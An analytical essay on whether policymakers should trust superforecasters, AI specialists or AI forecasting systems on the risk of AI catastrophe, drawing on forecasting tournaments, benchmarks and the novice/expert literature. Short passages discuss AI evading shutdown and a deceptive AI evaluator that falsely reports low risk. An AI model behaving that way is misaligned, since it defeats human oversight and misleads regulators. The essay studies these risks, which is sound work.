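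For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the sceptics and the concerned participants debated online and held video calls in pairs, summarising each other's views and looking for events by 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the response of governments and the public to AI, which had grown after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring.

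Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the sceptics and the concerned participants. Different views on whether powerful AI is coming don't seem to explain it either. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

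The two groups disagreed about what would follow, and how quickly. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed to the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived, and gave more weight to long theoretical arguments.

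The worried side's failure to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is weaker evidence against it than it looks, though one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary took it as strong evidence. The institute had picked sceptics whose estimates were still low after months of discussion in 2022, so the group was unlikely to include people whom these arguments could easily persuade.

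### Which events would change their minds?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into a few dozen forecasting questions. The table shows five of these questions, with each group's median chance that the event happens by 2030 and its median estimate of existential catastrophe in each case. The medians come from different people, so the figures in a row don't combine exactly.

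| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The 2022 tournament's median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
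| Major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The METR question would bring the two sides closer together than any other question, but it would close only about 5% of the gap. For the typical pair of opponents, the expected difference would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. If METR does report such abilities, the sceptics will have badly underestimated AI, since the concerned group thought this 25 times as likely as they did. Even then, the median sceptic would put the risk at only 1%.

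Part of the reason is that a person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to give later. Someone who now says 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later saying 1% or more. People with very low estimates must therefore expect most news to change those estimates very little.

For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The concerned participants would sharply lower their estimates if well-known safety researchers did, but this would not change the sceptics' estimates. The sceptics would raise theirs tenfold if superforecasters became worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a change of mind among trusted peers would signal surprising new evidence. Following trusted peers is reasonable for one person, but if everyone in a group waits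 for the others, the group may react late to the evidence.

Most of the questions stay open until about 2030. A question about whether something will happen by then can resolve early only if it does happen, so the first answers will tend to be the dramatic ones. The mathematics question appears to have resolved early, since AI has by now solved many open problems. The sceptics had given this event twice the probability that the concerned group had, so they forecast AI progress better on one of the first indicators to be settled. But neither group had expected the answer to change its risk estimates much. The sceptics' estimates for the two outcomes differed by 0.02 percentage points, and the concerned group's median was slightly lower if AI succeeded than if it didn't.

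## Should AI systems with good forecasting records be counted too?

If a good track record earns a person's estimates more weight, the same argument applies to AI systems, which now compete with people in forecasting contests. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) withdrew his claim of a year earlier that AI couldn't match the best people on social and political questions. By then AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest. He works with a company that builds such systems, so he isn't neutral, but two comparisons that are more systematic support the same conclusion.

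### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test with 500 questions in each round. A program generates half of them from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from Metaculus and similar platforms, where people have already estimated the probability of each event. The institute considers these "market questions" the better test of judgment, because the data questions reward looking things up.

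In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one about 41% of the time. It was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

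The AI systems and the superforecasters mostly answered different questions, because the superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024. The institute therefore adjusts scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, and a lower result is better. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that on the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173, and that Cassi's system got −0.0220 on later questions.

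Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared improving AI systems with a two-year-old sample of people, who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The age of the sample is a real weakness. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The complaint about people working alone is weaker, because the institute used the median of their forecasts, which captures much of the benefit of a team, though not what people learn from discussion.

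Some superforecasters had raised similar doubts before the result. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster on the institute's panel expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. One respondent pointed out that the institute tests many systems every two weeks, so one would eventually pass by chance. Luck is now a less likely explanation because systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind have all come close.

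### How much of the score comes from the market?

ForecastBench shows participants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a system can score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers as saying that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and that it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

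Dominus calculated what copying is worth on the benchmark's published scale, where 100 is perfect and answering 50% to everything scores 50:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

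The institute's test models lack the tools that competing systems use, so the first row understates what AI can do alone. But of the 527 entries Dominus checked, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correcting for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both beat the price significantly when each is tested alone. Testing them separately is reasonable because other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the analysis.

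Much of the market score of most AI entries therefore comes from the people who set the price. No market price with a good track record exists for an AI catastrophe, so a system's ForecastBench score is relevant only to the extent that it reflects something beyond the price. Even for the best systems, that margin is small and uncertain.

### Metaculus's contest between professionals and AI

Metaculus puts the same new questions to AI systems and to ten professionals. It chooses the professionals for their records and for explaining their reasoning clearly. They have three days per question and can discuss it with one another. The AI systems forecast in the last 90 minutes and can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picks its team of ten AI systems by their scores on a separate set of questions, so a lucky run on the shared questions can't put a system on the team.

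The score for each yes-or-no question is $100\ln(p_{\text{AI}}/p_{\text{pro}})$, where each $p$ is the probability a team gave to what happened. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The first two columns of the table come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The third converts each score into the probability the AI team would have given to the true outcome if the professionals had given it 50%.

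| Contest | AI team's average score | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer difference had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The true gap could therefore be around six points in either direction, so the contest doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good, but it does rule out a gap as large as the one in 2025. Four of the ten professionals scored higher than every individual AI system.

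This contest avoids the main problems with ForecastBench, since the professionals forecast the same questions at the same time as the AI systems and could work with one another. Both comparisons suggest that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months.

AI systems also have a practical advantage over people. Telling two good forecasters apart can take hundreds of resolved questions, and an AI system can answer that many in a few weeks. But companies replace their models every few months, so by the time a record is long enough to trust, the model may no longer be in use.

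### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the institute began to publish AI forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard that it updates weekly. Each model searches the web, reads sources, and gives probabilities with a short rationale and a list of the main sources it used. The dashboard reports the unweighted median of four models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The Forecasting Research Institute gave these medians at the launch:

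| Period | AI catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

For 2050, the four models' estimates of an AI catastrophe ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6% and a mean of 5.25%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so both of those must be between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the models therefore roughly agreed, and Opus 5's estimate was lower.

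The institute's human experts gave 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 4.2% for one from any cause. Subtracting leaves 2.2% for other causes, compared with 2.5% for the models. Medians don't subtract exactly, but nearly all of the disagreement between the humans and the models seems to be about AI.

The institute chose the dashboard's four models for their general ability, not their forecasting records. It took the highest scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many public benchmarks, and kept one model from each family. This is like choosing experts by their exam results. General ability and forecasting skill are correlated in AI models, but the institute also cites the July parity result as a reason to trust the dashboard, and Cassi's system, which led that ranking, isn't one of the four. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated that general models were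 about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

### Rare and conditional events

Researchers can check a forecast of 0.47% in a simulated world, because they can replay it many times instead of relying on one outcome. For *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran computer games and a disease model up to a chosen moment, then replayed each one 1,000 times from there to see how often an event followed. They gave 24 AI models a written report on the situation and asked for probabilities.

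The models greatly overestimated rare events. In a city-building game with random disasters, researchers asked the models about 940 events with a true probability of 5% or less. The average true probability was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. If the dashboard's models exaggerated by a factor of 3.3, as the best model in this test did, their 6% forecast for 2050 would fall to 1.8%, close to the human experts' 2%.

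There are good reasons not to apply this correction. Lee and colleagues ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, and the dashboard uses different models. The test also selected events by their true probability, which makes any imperfect forecaster's estimates look too high. Suppose a forecaster can't tell 1% events from 9% events and says 5% for both. If the two kinds are equally common, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but a grader who looks only at the 1% events will find the forecasts five times too high. And if the dashboard's models exaggerated the probability of every rare event, their estimate for catastrophes without AI should also be far above the humans' estimate, but it isn't.

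The models made a different error about growth, which they tended to underestimate. Outcomes should have exceeded their 75th percentiles a quarter of the time. In a strategy game in which civilisations expand over time, outcomes did so 55.8% of the time at the longest horizon, and for historical American measles cases the figure was 82.3%. Models that underestimate how far things can grow may also underestimate AI. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it seems to have solved one by September.

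Policymakers also need conditional forecasts, such as how the risk would change if AI progress sped up. In the strategy game, Lee and colleagues revealed one fact about the future and asked the models to revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. No model beat a rule that ignored the new fact and used the frequency of the event in other games.

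The dashboard relies on this skill when it estimates how AI progress affects risk. When each model assumed that the capability index would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take it from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Faster progress probably does raise the risk, but this estimate of how much is not very reliable.

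### Are the models independent of people and of one another?

The dashboard's medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 are 0.47%, 6% and 12.3%. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 0.35%, 5% and 12%. The similarity may be a coincidence, but the models learned from human writing and can search the web, so they may partly be repeating published estimates. If so, a policymaker who averages the two sets of forecasts is counting the 2022 experts twice. Researchers could check for this in the source lists that the models submit with their forecasts.

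In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three AI models and compared their errors with those of the site's users. Before ChatGPT's release, the users and the models tended to overestimate probabilities on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. This is only suggestive, because the correlation is based on five topics.

His evidence that models share errors is stronger. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro calculates that three such models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. His measure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because part of each error comes from the outcome itself. For example, two unrelated people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. He also used older models without web search, but newer models may be no more independent.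 *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer, and the dashboard's four models come from two companies.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. In Metaculus's summer contest, the median of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of ten did.

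It's therefore reasonable to count the dashboard as one forecast instead of four. Averaging its 6% for 2050 with the human experts' 2% gives 4%, while counting each model separately gives 4.6%. Whether to include AI forecasts at all matters much more, because including them doubles the experts' figure.

### Can AI systems judge the risk from AI?

OpenAI and Anthropic train the dashboard's models and profit from selling them, and their training could push a model's risk estimates up or down without outsiders noticing. The published estimates are higher than the human experts', so they don't look like corporate reassurance. A more serious problem would arise if AI systems became capable of deceiving people, because their forecasts would then be least reliable when the danger was greatest.

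Suppose a reliable AI evaluator reports low risk in 80% of safe situations and 20% of dangerous ones, and high risk in the rest. A low-risk report then favours safety by 4 to 1, and a high-risk report favours danger by the same ratio. Now suppose that in half of the dangerous situations the evaluator is deceptive and always reports low risk. It then reports low risk in 60% of dangerous situations, so a low-risk report favours safety by only 1.3 to 1. It reports high risk in 40% of dangerous situations instead of 80%, but a high-risk report still favours danger by 2 to 1. Regulators who suspect deception should therefore give high-risk AI forecasts somewhat more weight than low-risk ones.

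In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes using AI forecasts to trigger regulation despite this danger. AI evaluators would read each company's code, training runs and research notes, and estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1 to 12 months. If the estimates rose too high, regulators could pause development until the estimates fell. To make collusion harder, he would use evaluators of different origins and keep their identities secret from the companies.

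The evaluators would have inside information that superforecasters lack, so a good score on public questions wouldn't show how well they use it. Abaluck would first test them against human forecasters on events frequent enough to build up a record, such as model release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models and security incidents short of disaster.

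## Should outsiders defer to superforecasters, to AI specialists or to neither?

Regulators could test Abaluck's AI evaluators on events that happen often enough to score. A minister who hears a superforecaster and an AI specialist disagree about catastrophe has no such test, and rarely knows enough to judge their arguments. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably trust one expert more than another. He listed five kinds of evidence, and the table shows how much of each exists for AI risk.

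| Evidence | What a layperson would look for | What exists for AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Which expert answers the other's points | Plenty of debates, with no clear winner |
| Agreement | How many other experts take each side | Surveys and open letters, from people who often share sources |
| Credentials | Degrees, posts and ratings by other experts | Plenty, but they say little about forecasting skill |
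| Interests | Reasons to lie or to lean one way | Some on every side |
| Track records | Past answers that turned out right | Some on AI progress, none on catastrophe |

Only a specialist can check most steps in a technical argument, so hearing the argument seldom shows a layperson who is right. But a layperson can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns, however, that quick, polished answers may only show practice at debating.

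Debates about AI risk haven't shown laypeople which side to trust. In Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial collaboration, each side could summarise the other's best arguments, but hardly anyone changed their mind. Some exchanges in the 2022 tournament went worse. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger described exchanges that made no progress, in which experts took their estimates from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord and superforecasters replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence.

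Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because universities certify people who have mastered the methods and facts their teachers consider basic. For a minister, a doctorate in machine learning is therefore better evidence of someone's technical knowledge than of their ability to estimate the risk of extinction.

Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether people in Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and check. A layperson can therefore confirm that an astronomer's past predictions came true without learning any astronomy. The same method works for predictions about AI benchmarks. It fails for predictions of catastrophe, because by the time everyone could see who was right, it would be too late to act on that knowledge.

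### Clancy's case for superforecasters

Superforecasters have a track record, the kind of evidence Goldman values most, although it comes mainly from politics and economics. They also have less at stake in the answer than AI specialists do, since their standing depends on being accurate about many subjects and not on AI being important.

The economist Matt Clancy had to choose between the two groups in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), where he asked whether faster scientific progress would do more good than harm if it also helped terrorists to engineer deadly viruses. He took his estimates of the danger from the 2022 tournament. Once such viruses become possible, the experts' forecasts imply an extinction risk of about 0.023% a year, 143 times the superforecasters' 0.00016%. Clancy wrote that he lacked the expertise to judge the arguments himself, so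 he was in the position Goldman describes. He preferred the superforecasters for three reasons.

Participants who predicted other people's estimates well tended to give low estimates of risk themselves, but this may be only because their views were typical of the group.

Clancy also found signs of general pessimism. The tournament asked how likely a natural event, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The third of participants most worried about AI gave this a 0.14% chance, and the third least worried gave it 0.01%. Knowledge of AI doesn't help anyone estimate the risk from asteroids, so the gap probably reflects a general tendency to expect disaster or to dismiss it. Clancy thought the pessimists were more likely to be wrong. People who are too pessimistic have a reason to become experts on catastrophes,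 but he couldn't see why people who are too optimistic about catastrophes would be more likely to enter forecasting tournaments and do well. Superforecasters also get regular feedback that corrects excessive optimism, while experts on catastrophe may get none that corrects their pessimism.

This is the best of his three reasons, and it would apply to AI as well. It shows that at least one camp is biased, but deciding which one depends on a guess about who joins each group. Researchers could test that guess on asteroids and eruptions, because those have left a geological record going back millions of years.

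Clancy's last reason was the experts' track record. In a study of development projects with outcomes two to nine years ahead, superforecasters and academics were about equally good at single best guesses, but the superforecasters were better at giving ranges. In another study, experts estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks from 2013 to 2022. Adding up the experts' lowest estimates gives 1.23 expected attacks, the midpoints give 2.75 and the highest give 5.4. Only one attack seems to have happened, which slightly favours the low estimates. If attacks are independent and 2.75 was the right expectation, there was still about a 24% chance of one attack or none.

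Clancy put the chance that the superforecasters were right at about three in four, but that doesn't justify simply using their estimate. Giving it three-quarters of the weight and the experts' estimate the rest produces an average extinction risk of 0.0058% a year, which is 36 times the superforecasters' estimate and a quarter of the experts'. The experts' estimate is 143 times the superforecasters', so even a small weight on it raises the average a lot.

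His odds concern engineered pandemics. The case is weaker for AI, where the superforecasters in the same tournament underestimated technical progress by more than the subject experts did.

### The case against deferring to superforecasters on AI

In a 2026 online debate, one critic listed four possible grounds for deferring to someone. The person might have a good record in exactly the field in question, belong to a profession that selects strictly for being right (as mathematics does), consistently make correct arguments, or be both honest and much more intelligent than the listener. The critic argued that superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI.

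The critic pointed out that superforecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI benchmark scores, and argued that skill in geopolitics doesn't carry over to AI. The critic also thought that becoming a superforecaster was a much weaker filter than becoming a mathematician. Another participant guessed that 30% to 60% of full-time AI safety staff would qualify as superforecasters if they put in the time. The critic had talked to a few superforecasters and found them sensible but not well informed about AI. They mainly argued that new technologies have rarely threatened humanity with extinction. A former employee of a forecasting platform had also met forecasters who hardly knew the arguments for AI risk and weren't interested in them.

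The complaint about benchmarks is well supported for 2022 but is becoming out of date. By spring 2026, superforecasters' predictions about how long a software task AI can complete looked better than the experts'. The complaint about ignorance comes from private conversations, and the adversarial collaboration is evidence against it. The sceptics there may have been wrong, but they could explain the other side's arguments.

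A defender of deferring to superforecasters answered that experts are often overrated in complex fields. Estimating AI risk means predicting regulation, the spread of AI through the economy and technical progress, and nobody has a record across all three. If mistakes in the field are hard to detect, there is less reason to trust the specialists too. The defender accepted that the benchmark errors were a reason to trust superforecasters less, but asked how much less, and whether people who had done better on benchmarks had done better on questions that resemble catastrophe.

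The defender also called the critic's reasoning circular, because the critic had strong views on how to think about AI and took superforecasters' disagreement with those views as a sign that they reasoned badly. The critic admitted to using personal views to judge theirs, but denied that this was circular, arguing that making good arguments is a proper reason to trust people and that one can only check whether they do by using one's own judgment. The critic added that the dispute was mainly about which past cases to compare AI with. If AI is like most new technologies, the base rate of extinction is very low, but the critic thought it was more like the arrival of a new species.

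The critic's answer works for someone who can judge the arguments. An AI researcher who finds a clear mistake in a superforecaster's reasoning is right to trust that superforecaster less. A minister usually can't find such mistakes and would have to take the critic's word for them. The minister would then be deferring to the critic, and would need to check the critic's record.

Another participant in the debate placed forecasting questions on a scale from geopolitics to chess. Generalists do well on geopolitics, but nobody would ask them for the best move in a chess game. Nobody knows where AI catastrophe belongs, and different parts of the question probably belong in different places. Whether a training method will make a model deceptive is closer to chess, and whether governments will react in time is closer to geopolitics.

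### Why short-run habits may fail on long-range questions

The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives a different reason for caution. Forecasters get no feedback on questions about 2100, and the habits they learn from short-run questions may mislead them. Expecting things to change more slowly than people think works well for questions that resolve within a year, but it may work badly over several decades, and forecasters may not notice that they are doing it.

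Sempere illustrates the problem with a world in which a major catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. On average it takes 50 years for one to occur, and until then people who say 2% will have worse records than people who say nearly 0%. There is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe. The example gives one answer to Clancy, who couldn't see why people too optimistic about catastrophe would do well in tournaments. But saying 2% about something that doesn't happen adds only 0.0004 to the Brier score for that question, so a tournament would hardly select for this mistake alone. Tournaments are more likely to select for a general habit of predicting little change, which improves scores on the ordinary questions that decide who wins.

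The evidence on long-range forecasting skill is thin. Sempere quotes Tetlock's 2015 view that, apart from lucky hits, nobody can predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. Sempere also notes that the experts in *Long range subjective probability* achieved a Brier score of 0.07 on forecasts 25 years ahead. However, those forecasts were about things that rarely change, such as national borders. If changes happened in 8% of cases, someone who answered 8% every time would also score about 0.07.

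Sempere also objects to how forecasters work. Public platforms pay little or nothing, and some scoring rules reward answering many questions, so forecasters usually spend little time on each. Long-range questions can also distort the incentive to be honest. A forecaster asked whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth has reason to answer "no", because a prize for correctly answering "yes" would be worth very little to someone already unimaginably rich.

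One option is to collect both short-run and long-run forecasts about AI, then weight the long-run forecasts by short-run accuracy once the short-run questions resolve. Sempere calls this a "Faustian bargain" because short-run skill may not carry over, but thinks it could still be reasonable if the other methods are bad enough. Deferring to pundits may well be worse. Deferring to a brilliant theorist who understands AI might be better, but a layperson would have to know who that is. Sempere belongs to the forecasting group Samotsvety, so this criticism comes from a forecaster.

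### The case for and against AI specialists

Karger told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the argument for specialists is strongest if AI is changing so fast that only people working at the frontier understand what is happening. Superforecasters proved themselves in ordinary times, and the current period may be different. AI specialists can also explain how a system works and why it might fail, which gives officials more to act on than a numerical forecast.

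But AI specialists differ in what they know. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many of the AI experts it surveyed were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Those least familiar with these ideas were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn the arguments. To find out which, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they studied the subject, which a single survey can't do.

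Selection alone could substantially raise a field's average estimate. Suppose half of a group of students think the risk is 1% and half think it is 10%, and the second group is five times as likely to take jobs in AI safety. The students' average is 5.5%, but the average among those who enter the field is 8.5%, although nobody has learned anything new.

Selection affects superforecasters too. Three of them told Karger they didn't want to join the 2022 tournament because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't serious. The superforecasters who did take part may therefore have been more worried than the rest. Karger also suspected that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather spend their time reducing the risks. If so, the gap between the full groups could be wider than the tournament measured. He also warned that the truth need not lie between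 the two groups' estimates. People may be bad at judging very small probabilities, in which case both estimates could be too high.

Money and status can also influence specialists. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He adds that a whole research community can share a bias, for instance by exaggerating its findings to win funding, and that outsiders have trouble noticing this because the other experts they might ask have the same bias.

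It is harder to tell which way people's interests bias their views on AI. Company leaders gain from reassuring regulators, but they may also gain from describing their products as immensely powerful. Safety researchers depend on funders who take the risk seriously. Because the bias could run in either direction, an accusation of it is weak without evidence like the drug study's, and no comparable study seems to exist for estimates of AI risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned risks of about 10% to 25% while continuing to develop AI at full speed. They may not believe their own numbers, or they may think rivals would build the technology anyway. A layperson can't tell which, so these estimates deserve less weight than the speakers' inside knowledge would otherwise justify.

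### What shared opinions do to a headcount

When experts disagree, it is tempting to count how many are on each side. Goldman's objection is that a guru with a thousand obedient followers supplies one opinion and not a thousand. He shows this with probability theory. Let $H$ be the claim that the risk is high, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts saying so. Hearing both multiplies the odds of $H$ by

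$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}$$

If the second expert is just as likely to follow the first when the claim is false as when it is true, the second fraction equals 1 and the agreement adds nothing. Suppose each expert, judging alone, would say the risk is high 80% of the time if it is and 40% of the time if it isn't. Here is how much their agreement is worth:

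| Second expert | What the second expert adds | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 2 | 4 to 1 |
| Copies the first half the time | 1.3 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Always copies the first | 1 | 2 to 1 |

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement is informative in at least one sort of case. If the follower chose the guru after comparing several people's past predictions, a newcomer who knows nothing about the guru can treat that choice as evidence of the guru's reliability. The choice adds little for someone who has already checked the guru's record.

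AI specialists aren't obedient followers, but many read the same papers, attend the same conferences and talk to one another, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose $n$ people are equally accurate, each with an average squared error of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two of them have correlation $r$. The average of their estimates then has a squared error of

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}$$

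The average of $m$ independent people would have a squared error of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people that the group is worth:

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For 50 specialists with $r=0.5$, this is $50/25.5$, or about two. Adding more people hardly helps, because $m$ can never exceed $1/r$:

| Number of people | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
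| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same formula for people who state probabilities. In Kahn's example, two slightly overconfident forecasters assign probabilities of 70% and 80% to an event with a prior probability of 50%. The best combined estimate is 76% if their errors are almost perfectly correlated, but 88% if their errors are unrelated, because each forecaster then adds separate evidence.

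The formula also applies to superforecasters, who share training, habits and often the same public sources. In the 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe. If $r$ is 0.5 within each group, the superforecasters count as 1.98 independent people and the experts as 1.94. The median of all 118 estimates would nearly always be typical of the superforecasters, because there are more of them. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) recommends a better method when experts form separate clusters, averaging within each cluster and then taking a weighted average of the results. With $r=0.5$ and equal accuracy, the two groups would get almost the same weight.

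Nobody knows the real value of $r$, the correlation between specialists' errors, for estimates of catastrophe. Agreement doesn't raise $r$ when each specialist has independently found the right answer. Researchers can estimate $r$ only on questions that have resolved, and errors on those questions may be more or less correlated than errors about 2100. Still, even if $r$ is only 0.1, a thousand signatures on an open letter are worth no more than ten independent judgments.

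### Reporting one's own view without deferring

The critic of superforecasters also argued that people should defer less in general. If everyone constantly adjusts their views towards everyone else's, fewer people have new ideas, early mistakes spread, and people end up repeating conclusions they can't explain. On this view, people should say what their own reasoning suggests, even if this makes them less accurate on average, because it gives others more to learn from.

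An example shows the benefit and the drawback of deferring. In each of two groups, ten people estimate a quantity, with unrelated errors and an average squared error of 1 each. In one group, everyone reports their own estimate. In the other, the first person speaks and the other nine move halfway towards that person's answer.

| | Average squared error of each of the nine | Average squared error of the group's average |
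|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports their own estimate | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Nine people move halfway to the first speaker | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Deferring halves each follower's error but more than triples the error of the group's average, because the followers all repeat the first speaker's mistake. This is a good reason for survey organisers to collect estimates before people talk, and for specialists to publish their own judgments. People who have to act should use the average, since any single estimate in a group that doesn't defer has ten times the squared error of that group's average.

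The defender of superforecasters doubted that independent reasoning escapes groupthink, because the people around us influence which objections we hear and which assumptions seem natural. The defender also thought people were too quick to conclude that they should trust themselves when there is no clear expert. The suggested compromise was to argue from one's own view but act in a way that allows for other people's views.

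A minister with no background in AI would make a serious mistake by relying on personal judgment. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for a layperson to settle an issue on which experts disagree, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. The 2022 tournament supports this, since educated members of the public did far worse than both superforecasters and experts on the questions that have resolved.

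A minister may not have to choose between the groups. Karger advises decision-makers to try both groups' numbers and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk that AI causes extinction by 2100, and count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. The measure would save about 3 million lives on average if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right, and 24 million if the experts' 3% is right. If it costs $1 billion, that is at most about $330 per life, and it is worth doing whichever group is right. If it costs $50 trillion, that is about $16 million per life on the superforecasters' estimate and $2 million on the experts'. A government willing to pay up to $10 million to save a life would then fund the measure only if it believed the experts, so it would have to choose between the groups.

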